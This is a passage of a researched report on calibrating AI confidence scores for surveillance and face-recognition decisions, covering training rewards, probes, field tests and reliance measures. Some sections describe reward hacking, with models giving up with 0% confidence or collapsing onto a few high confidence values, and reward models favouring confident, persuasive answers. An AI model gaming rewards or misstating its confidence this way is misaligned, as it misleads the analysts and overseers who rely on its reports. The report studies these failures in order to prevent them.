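| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model's calibration worse on unfamiliar questions. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error by more than half, but the remaining gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points, which is wider than the entire range from zero to the 17% threshold for a street stop. The model trained with the Brier term also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

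Training with the reward reduced error more than asking the model to reflect on its doubts. Telling the ordinary model to reflect cut its error on familiar questions only from 37% to 34%. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9% even when it skipped the reflection. It also wrote less than half as much text when it did so, which would matter to an agency scoring millions of messages.

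Other researchers have modelled confidence as a bet, in which a larger stake wins more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025; also cited as Stangel et al.) used the logarithmic rule to set the payoffs. The model first wrote its answer, then gave a number from 0 to 10 as its bet. Training applied only to the bet. On trivia questions, the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 34.6% to 2.3%, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reward to medical diagnosis.

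A summary of a case file contains many claims, so one confidence score at the end doesn't show how certain each claim is. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposed judging such a text by how well a reader can use it to forecast the answers to related questions. The reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and a proper scoring rule grades those forecasts. If a summary says that a sender "probably" owns a van, the reader might put the chance at 70%, and the wording is well calibrated if about 70% of senders described this way own one.

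### Rewards that teach a model to give up

A model trained only to minimize Brier loss, with no reward for right answers, can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success loses 0.24 on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much weight a reward can give to calibration before this happens. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions with some of the source text removed.

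| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, minus the Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers, minus the logarithmic loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the Brier loss alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With twice the Brier loss, an honest attempt has an expected reward of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative when *p* is below 50%. With the logarithmic loss, the break-even point is about 65%. Below those points the model gets a higher reward by giving up, and some trained models did answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The relative loss of accuracy was largest on hard questions, where an analyst would most want help. Scaling the logarithmic loss down to about a fifth removed the problem in practice.

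This trick works only on open-ended questions, such as who owns a van. It fails for a classifier that chooses between "threat" and "harmless", because 0% confidence in "harmless" means 100% confidence in "threat".

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the intended direction. An agency worried about false stops would do better to raise its threshold for acting than to use an underconfident model, because a threshold affects only one decision, while a deliberately low probability misleads everyone who uses it.

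### Confidence that collapses to a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, and models seldom report low confidence before this training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and mostly reported high confidence even when they were wrong. They proved that how strongly training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value is limited by how often the model uses that value. For a value that appears in 1% of answers, the push is at most a hundredth of the gap between the best and worst expected rewards.

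A model can then lower its average calibration error by switching among a few high confidence values, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. After training with the Brier term, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the extreme case, the model reports its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer, which gives a low ECE but is useless for telling which answers are right.

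Wang and colleagues address this by showing the model a full range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They collect 50 of its answers to each question and give each one a target confidence halfway between the share that were right and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. This preparation improved all five reward methods they tried. On unfamiliar tasks, it cut the ECE of Damani and colleagues' method from 31% to 18%, and the other four had ECEs between 17% and 19%. Reporting confidence on a scale of 101 values also gave a lower error than choosing among "low", "medium" and "high".

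*CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar collapse in estimates that a model gives before it starts reasoning, and avoids it by training those estimates first. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written number with two reserved symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes confidence from the relative probability that the model gives to each. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and developers can correct it directly instead of waiting for the model to produce a better number by chance. On mathematics and code, this gave better accuracy and calibration than the methods that write the number out.

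Researchers disagree about whether one reward should cover both accuracy and calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration pull training in conflicting directions, and they reward the answer and the confidence separately. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible result and not the steps towards it. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the choice made little difference on unfamiliar tasks, with an ECE of 32% for separate rewards and 31% for the combined one. Tan and colleagues point out another weakness of the separate confidence reward, which uses an absolute error and so is not a proper scoring rule. With the targets of 80% and 30% from the example above, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to report 80% confidence, although only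 60% of its answers are right.

### Stated numbers, repeated answers and internal activations

Asking a language model to state a number is only one way to measure its confidence. An agency can also ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree, so 14 identical answers out of 20 suggest 70% confidence. Or engineers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers computed in the model's inner layers (its activations) to estimate whether the answer is right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe and the betting method on trivia questions, compared all these methods on trivia, and then tested three of them on unfamiliar questions. The figures are calibration errors (ECE).

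| Source of confidence | Trivia | Common sense | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, no training | 34.6% | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 11.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Probe | 1.9% | 48.2% | 21.0% |
| Stated number after betting-style training | 2.3% | 29.3% | 11.5% |

The probe was the best method on familiar questions and the worst on common-sense questions. On medical questions, it gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 66% for the trained model. Damani and colleagues found the same weakness in a probe whose error rose from 10% on familiar questions to 38% on unfamiliar ones.

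*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) helps explain why probes do worse on unfamiliar data. A new probe trained on that data works well, so the activations still contain information about whether an answer is correct, but their relationship to correctness has changed. The problem is worse for long answers. According to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes work reasonably well on new questions about the same subject but not consistently on a new subject. A probe trained on threats might therefore work on new threats but fail on fraud.

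Two studies found better results for probes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), news events that a model gave a 93% chance happened 70% of the time. A probe was better calibrated, including on a sports news source absent from its training, though the task was the same. On that source, its expected calibration error was 6.4%, compared with 17.8% for the model's stated probabilities. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers. Probes did best on one unfamiliar dataset, but on another they did worse than stated confidence for several models. They needed a tenth as many model runs as sampling repeated answers did.

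Agreement across repeated answers has the least evidence behind it on unfamiliar tasks, and it can't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. If a model misreads a slang term the same way every time, its answers will agree completely. Confidence scores that a model states without being trained to do so are also fragile. Earlier work reviewed in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they shift with the wording of the request.

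Training can also combine two of the sources by teaching a model to state a probe's estimates. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used this method, which cut the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter model from 17.8% to 2.4% on familiar questions and from 54.2% to 11.3% on unfamiliar ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that calibration training mostly brings out a signal the model already contains, which may explain why this is possible.

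Training a model to state its uncertainty as a number has the best record on unfamiliar tasks, but the errors in these studies still ranged from about 11 to 48 percentage points, depending on the training method and the task. Probes need access to a model's activations, which commercial services that return only text do not provide, so they are mainly an option for models that an agency runs itself.

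### Training for the analyst's decision

A reward based on the Brier rule can be derived from one based on a confidence threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a user who accepts an answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds *t*, and penalizes errors by *t*/(1 − *t*), as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. It scales this reward to keep the penalties finite, then averages it evenly over all thresholds to get the Brier-based reward. Training with that reward therefore prepares a model for every threshold equally.

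Tan and colleagues describe the general form, in which *w*(*t*) is the importance of each threshold:

reward if right = ∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) d*t*, and reward if wrong = −∫₀^*q* *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*.

Whatever weights a designer chooses, no report scores higher on average than the true probability. A police force that stops people above 17% and sends armed officers above 75% could put most of the weight near those two thresholds. It should not put all the weight at 17%, because reports of 18% and 95% would then receive the same score and training would not teach the system to distinguish them.

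Another approach is to state the threshold in the prompt and train the model to answer or abstain accordingly, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). An agency could then change its threshold without retraining the model. Training with an earlier method of this kind did not make models behave differently at different thresholds, so a buyer should test whether changing the threshold changes the model's behavior.

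Decision calibration is a weaker requirement than full calibration: users must be able to correctly predict the average loss from the actions they take on a system's probabilities. With two possible outcomes, the average reported probability among all the cases that lead to each action must equal the share of those cases that are real targets. Suppose a system gives 30% to 100 people and 60% to another 100, and 45 people in each group are targets. Officers who stop everyone above 17% stop all 200, expect 90 targets and find 90, so the errors do them no harm. Officers who stop only people above 50% expect 60 targets and find 45. An agency with few labels may be able to check one share per action when it cannot check the whole calibration curve, but it has to check again whenever someone uses the probabilities for a new purpose.

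Even a fully calibrated probability can mislead someone who combines it with their own impression. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) studies people who trust a prediction more when the classifier's confidence is higher, as its participants did. This is sensible only if the chance of being right rises with both the classifier's confidence and the person's own. The paper calls this property human alignment and found that it failed in three tasks, on art, sarcasm and census data. When it fails, people can't make the best possible decisions by always trusting higher confidence more.

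For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated system reports 60% confidence in each of 200 matches, and 120 are right. Officers who first look at the faces feel sure about 100 of the matches and doubtful about the other 100.

| Officer's first impression | System's report | Matches that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60% | 45 of 100 |
| Doubtful | 60% | 75 of 100 |

This could happen if officers feel surest when two people share a beard or a jacket, which strangers often do. Anyone would trust a match more when both the officer and the system favoured it, but those matches are less likely to be correct. A developer can fix this by calibrating separately for each impression, so that the system reports 45% for matches the officer favoured and 75% for the others. This requires enough labelled cases for each impression. It also requires officers to record a judgement before they see the score,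 which is another reason to use that procedure.

### Poor labels and persuasive answers

Labels are easy to produce in question answering because a program can compare each answer with the known one, but they still contain errors. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if enough of its words overlapped with the reference, and Tan and colleagues warn that grading mistakes can affect a model's confidence. Surveillance labels are scarcer because a random sample of passers-by contains very few targets.

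Surveillance labels are also more biased. A system trained on reviewers' verdicts learns to predict those verdicts, just as a calibrator does. If an alert has an 8% chance of being right, reviewers with the acceptance rates from the experiment by Howard and colleagues would confirm it with a probability of 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.19, or about 23%. The system would learn to report 23%, which is above the threshold for a stop. More labels of the same kind would reinforce the error.

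The way an agency assigns blame can also distort training. If the agency punishes a developer only for the system's worst single error, the developer has a reason to make the system report 50% in every case, because that report always has a Brier loss of 0.25 and any other report risks a higher one. The agency can remove this incentive by judging the average loss over many cases.

Rewarding approval is more dangerous, because it can make a system persuasive instead of accurate. Many developers train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models favour answers stated with high confidence. Rewarding a triage system each time an analyst accepted an alert would also encourage it to state high confidence. Suppose analysts accept 80% of alerts labelled 95%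 and half of those labelled 60%. The system would receive more reward by labelling every alert 95%, and its acceptance rate would look like evidence of quality. Grading an analyst's forecasts against what happened avoids this, provided that someone establishes the outcome without relying on the alert.

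## Testing the reports and the decisions together

People can make poor decisions even with a perfectly calibrated system. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, showed this with 703 people playing an online card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI system's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated system, but the researchers varied which cards they saw. In one group, the visible cards misled players in the same direction as the system's figure. When players in that group first guessed the less likely colour, their rate of switching to the better guess was at least 15 percentage points lower than in the other two groups.

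A test of the system alone would have given the same result for all three groups. An agency therefore has to test the system's probabilities, the analyst's understanding of them, and the final action.

| Layer | What testers record | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The system's probabilities | The stated probability and the truth | Alerts given 30% are right 10% of the time |
| The analyst's understanding | The probability the analyst writes down before acting | The analyst reads 30% as 10% |
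| The action | What officers do and what follows | The analyst writes 30% but ignores the alert for fear of blame |

With the losses used earlier, ignoring 100 alerts that each have a 30% chance of being right leads to an expected loss of 3,000 units, while stopping everyone leads to 1,400. The loss is the same whether an analyst ignores the alerts because they misread the probability or because they fear blame, but a clearer display will help only with the misreading.

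### Testing the system where it will run

The same police face recognition software performed very differently in two British tests, both at a match threshold of 55. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), it found people on the watchlist 89% of the time, using 2022 video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras among London crowds. In Chelmsford, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police vans, and the system identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Essex Police (2026) commissioned both studies to assess the algorithm it uses.

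Differences in cameras, angles or crowds may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a force can't assume that a detection rate measured in one place will hold in another. Even within London, the rate ranged from 84% one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus. The volunteers walked only on bright, sunny days, so the results don't cover rain or darkness.

A force should run its own test and report the results separately for each of these factors:

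| Factor | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Site | Every type of place, such as a station entrance and a wide street |
| Camera | Every model, and the same model after a software update |
| Image quality | Bands of face size, blur and angle |
| Group | Ethnicity, sex and age, in combination as well as separately |
| Time | Day and night, summer and winter |

Testers cannot test every combination, because four sites, three bands of image quality, six groups and two times of day already make 144. They should choose beforehand a few combinations that are likely to go badly, such as small faces at night. Choosing beforehand matters because 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level have a 64% chance of falsely showing at least one difference.

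The test also needs a realistic base rate. Testers can use many volunteers to measure how often the system finds a target, measure false alerts on the ordinary crowd, and then calculate the positive predictive value at the base rate expected on the street. They should not quote accuracy for the artificial mix of volunteers and crowd. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) describes a 1986 study with a similar problem. American police officers trained to recognise drug use judged that all 173 drivers they examined had taken drugs, and blood tests agreed for 94%. But other officers had already arrested these drivers because they seemed drugged, so if the examiners had tossed a coin for each driver, about 94% of their "yes" answers would also have been right.

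### How wide the error bars are

Suppose 20 volunteers on a test watchlist walk past a camera and the system finds 18 of them, or 90%. A standard 95% confidence interval for a share *p* of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With 20 volunteers and a 90% detection rate, the interval is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or 70% to 97%, so the system might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of targets. With 200 volunteers and the same detection rate, the interval narrows to 85–93%. Having the 20 volunteers walk past ten times each does not have the same effect, because if the system misses someone once, it is likely to miss them again.

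False alerts are harder to measure because they are rarer. To produce more of them, the National Physical Laboratory used a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far larger than any police force would use in the street. Even so, only three volunteers triggered a false alert at a threshold of 55. With so few, the true rate could easily be a fifth of the measured rate or three times as high. The laboratory judged the software equitable at that threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant, but three false alerts could hardly have produced a significant difference. At a threshold of 50, where false alerts were more common, the differences between groups were significant.

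When testers see no errors in *n* independent cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces this year without a false match, according to a company announcement described in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. That puts the average rate below about 1 in 118,000, but it only shows that the rate for a group making up 2% of passers-by is below about 1 in 2,400.

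### Measures of reliance

When analysts answer both before and after seeing a system's output, testers can calculate several measures of reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple ones. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. Neither distinguishes a good switch from a bad one. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them:

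relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Ideally, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100%. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the people planning meals for diabetes scored 42% (200/481) for relative AI reliance and 54% (109/203) for relative self-reliance.

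Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring reliance, because someone can report high trust in a system without being able to recognise its errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Twenty of them used lay participants, so little of this evidence comes from professionals doing their own work.

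Accuracy is also a poor substitute because it can rise while people accept more wrong advice. Suppose analysts review 200 alerts, half of them correct, first without scores and then with scores.

| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Targets confirmed | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Innocent people confirmed | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 82.5% |
| Total cost if officers stop those confirmed | 4,200 | 1,500 |
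| Total cost if armed police respond | 7,000 | 8,500 |

As before, a miss counts as 100 units of harm, a false stop as 20 and a false armed response as 300. Showing the score greatly reduces harm if a confirmed alert leads to a brief stop, but increases it if armed police respond. The gain in accuracy also depends on the share of alerts that are correct. If only 20 of the 200 alerts were correct and the analysts behaved the same way, showing the score would lower accuracy from 87% to 76.5%.

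A real experiment produced a similar pattern. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people with some knowledge of AI review 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The system was right about 14 of the alerts. Some participants saw only its verdict, some could also consult a dashboard of explanations, and some could question a chatbot.

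| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but with explanations, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it far more often when the system was wrong. Accuracy still rose because the system was usually right, and copying every verdict would have scored 70%. The self-reliance figures are imprecise because they rest on at most six alerts per person. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a weaker version of this pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall, but people overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without (40.0%), a difference that could be due to chance.

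### What a rational analyst could have achieved

Relative reliance also has a weakness, because it evaluates decisions in hindsight. If an analyst accepts a match with a well-founded probability of 90% and the match turns out to be wrong, the measure counts a mistake even though the decision was sensible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

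Their method uses cases where the person's first answer differs from the system's. Suppose an officer and a face recognition system disagree about 100 pairs of pictures.

| | System right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sharp pairs | 54 | 6 |
| 40 blurred pairs | 12 | 28 |

Always following the system gives 66 right answers, and always following the officer gives 34. The higher figure, 66, is the rational baseline. A rational decision-maker who could see the picture quality would follow the system on sharp pairs and the officer on blurred ones, getting 54 + 28 = 82 right answers, which is the rational benchmark. Combining the system and the officer could therefore add at most 16 right answers to the baseline.

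Now suppose the officer follows the system on 50 sharp pairs and 20 blurred ones, chosen without regard to who is right. The expected number of right answers is 45 + 1 + 6 + 14 = 66, the same as the baseline. Ideally, the officer would have followed the system 60 times and got 82 right. An officer who followed it 70 times, but on the best cases, would have got 78 right. The reliance loss, from following the system too often, is therefore 82 − 78 = 4 answers. The discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases, is 78 − 66 = 12. As shares of the 16-answer difference between 82 and 66, these losses are 25% and 75%. Telling this officer to trust the system less would recover at most four answers, while help with recognising blurred pairs could recover up to 12.

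The calculation works equally well when decisions are scored by their consequences instead of by the number of right answers. It can also change the conclusion of an experiment. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school entrance questions with an AI system's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the system too much. People did over-rely, but this had little effect on their results, and most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from human judgement, so no display could have made the team much better than the AI alone.

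A third reanalysis supports testing understanding and action separately. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated the chance that a defendant would be arrested again and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. They did better on the estimates than on the predictions, and their predictions did not follow consistently from their estimates.

The benchmark is hard to estimate for photographs because every pair is different. It is too high if testers treat each pair as its own category, because the imaginary decision-maker then knows every answer, and it may be too low if they group similar pairs. Guo, Wu and colleagues calculate both versions, and an agency should too.

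### Test cases hidden in live work

Analysts may behave differently in an experiment than they do in their ordinary work. Airports deal with this through threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener misses a test item, the system records that.

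In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 tests per screener, depending on the period.

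The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly half again the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found more of the projected items than the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of actual threats.

One reason may be that some test images look artificial, for example when a bomb appears to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images. Threats that lined up unnaturally with other items occurred in almost one image in six and were easier to find. The effect was small, as the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% without these threats rather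 than 11.7%. Familiarity with the images may be a larger problem. Scores at Buser and colleagues' airport rose over the four years, and the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

The frequency of test threats also affects the scores. The airport inserted them into 2.9% of bags, far more often than real bombs appear. This high rate is partly deliberate, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, but it also means the scores measure how screeners perform when they expect to find something.

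A face recognition team could insert photographs of consenting volunteers into its review queue, as long as the software reveals each test before anyone acts on the analyst's verdict. The tests should include lookalikes as well as true matches, because similar airport systems measure misses but not false alarms. They should also preserve the usual share of correct alerts. If 8 of 100 daily alerts are correct and the agency adds ten true matches, that share doubles to about 16% and analysts learn to accept more alerts.

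Keeping the real mix of correct and false alerts makes testing slow. If one alert in 12 is correct, a test needs 1,200 alerts to include 100 true matches. An analyst who receives three test alerts a day would need 400 working days, but a team of 20 would need 20 days. The agency should therefore use the tests to judge its display and procedures rather than to rank its staff.

### Cases that nobody checks

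Operational records can make a poor system look excellent. Essex Police had reported one incorrect alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A system could have this record and still miss half of the people on the watchlist, as this one did in Chelmsford, because nobody checks the passers-by who trigger no alert.

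Statisticians call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a correct answer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medicine has the same problem, since patients with a normal test result seldom have the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people screened for cancer.

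| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the 40 biopsied people with normal scans are typical of all 400 with normal scans, there were about 50 cancers among those 400 and 67 among the people with abnormal scans. In that case, the scan found only 57% of the cancers.

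The correction is fragile. If biopsies had found one cancer among the 40 instead of two, the corrected figure would have been 87% instead of 77%. The correction also fails if doctors chose those 40 because something else worried them, and police choose whom to investigate for similar reasons.

Reviewing more alerts does not reveal the cases a classifier missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined an AI system that labelled job advertisements. About 95% of its positive labels were right, yet an estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low, mainly because of advertisements the system had missed.

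Flagged cases need careful labels as well, because a database that counted arrests as correct matches would have recorded the match to Robert Dillon as correct. Testers should require proof of identity, such as fingerprints, and keep a separate category for unresolved cases. If 60 of 100 alerts prove right, 20 prove wrong and 20 remain unresolved, the share of correct alerts is between 60% and 80%. Reporting only the 75% of resolved alerts that were correct would hide that range.

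### Random audits and their cost to privacy

Auditors can find misses directly by checking a random sample of the cases the system did not flag. Suppose a message system flags 50 threats a month and leaves 9,940 messages unflagged. Auditors read 1,000 of the unflagged messages at random and find five threats. The best estimate is about 50 missed threats, but the 95% interval runs from 16 to 116, so the system might catch anywhere from 30% to 76% of threats.

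As with calibration labels, auditors can learn more by oversampling the most informative cases, which here are the messages just below the threshold. They still need some from the bottom of the ranking, because a system that misunderstands a slang term may give a real threat a very low score.

An audit that measures errors differs from one that corrects them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random checking as a baseline for keeping uncorrected errors below a limit. To guarantee a 5% limit for any system, random checking must cover 95% of decisions. Methods that use the system's confidence to choose what to check are meant to avoid much of that work. An agency could use them to catch mistakes, but it would still need random checks with known selection rates to estimate how many errors remain.

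Of the 1,000 messages in the example, 995 were harmless, and strangers read them although nothing had raised suspicion. With live cameras, checking people who triggered no alert would also be intrusive and would achieve almost nothing. In the watchlist example, one of the 99,891 people who triggered no alert was a target, so identifying 1,000 of them at random would have a 1% chance of finding that person. Putting volunteers on a test watchlist is a much better way to measure misses in the street.

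Random audits are easier to defend for messages that an agency already holds lawfully. An outside body could approve the sample size, software could remove names before anyone reads the text, and auditors could delete their copies after labelling. The agency must decide beforehand what auditors should do if they find a threat. Ignoring it could be dangerous, but if auditors can open investigations freely, the audit becomes another form of surveillance.

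### A trial of four displays

No experiment described so far has compared the main ways of showing uncertainty to working surveillance analysts. A trial could do this by randomly assigning analysts to one of four displays for face searches, where they have time to compare pictures.

| Display | What the analyst sees beside the two faces |
|---|---|
| No score | Nothing |
| Raw score | "Similarity 93" |
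| Calibrated probability | "About 30%: 64 of 212 similar alerts were right" |
| Probability with abstention | The same, or "Not assessed: image too poor" |

Comparing neighbouring rows would separate the effects of showing a number, calibrating it and allowing the system to decline. All analysts should have the same candidates, training time and rules for action. Each analyst should keep one display throughout, because someone who has learned that "93" often means 30% would carry that knowledge over to another display.

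*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) supports this kind of design. It proposes randomising whether people see an AI recommendation while leaving every final decision to them, which allows a fair comparison despite selective labels. The same data can also bound how well the AI would have done alone.

Most of the evidence should come from hidden test cases with known answers, in the normal mix of matches and lookalikes. The main outcome would be the total cost of errors per 1,000 cases, using costs that the agency fixes beforehand. The report should also give these results separately:

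- the share of innocent people confirmed and the share of targets missed, for each demographic group;
- the gap between the probabilities analysts wrote down and the observed frequencies;
- relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, for the three displays that show the system's output;
- the time per case, and what eventually happened to every case the system declined.

To measure relative reliance, the trial must record an analyst's answer before showing the score, but answering first itself protects the analyst's judgement. The trial should therefore ask for a first answer in only a random quarter of cases and analyse those cases separately.

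The trial has to be large. If analysts without a score confirm 10% of innocent people, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% under any of the other three displays, the trial needs about 910 independent judgements per display. But judgements by the same analyst are correlated. If each analyst judges 100 innocent faces and the correlation is 0.05, the number rises to 910 × (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 5,400. That means 55 analysts per display and 220 in all, so several forces would have to take part. With one match in 12 cases, each display would have only about 500 true matches, so the trial could detect a fall in the share of targets found only if it was about 11 percentage points or more.

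An independent committee should see the results as they arrive and apply stopping rules that the agency has published in advance:

- Pause the whole trial if officers arrest or use force on someone because of a match without independent evidence.
- Stop a display at the halfway point if it has produced more false confirmations or more misses than the no-score display, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.
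- Pause both probability displays if fewer than 18 of the first 100 resolved alerts given "30%" prove right. This would happen less than 1% of the time if the figure were correct.
- Pause the abstention display if declined cases wait longer than a fixed limit, such as one working day.

The committee should run the trial to its full length even if a display looks successful at first. Early gains in accuracy would come mostly from common, easy cases, and measuring the rare errors that lead to wrongful arrests will take the whole trial.
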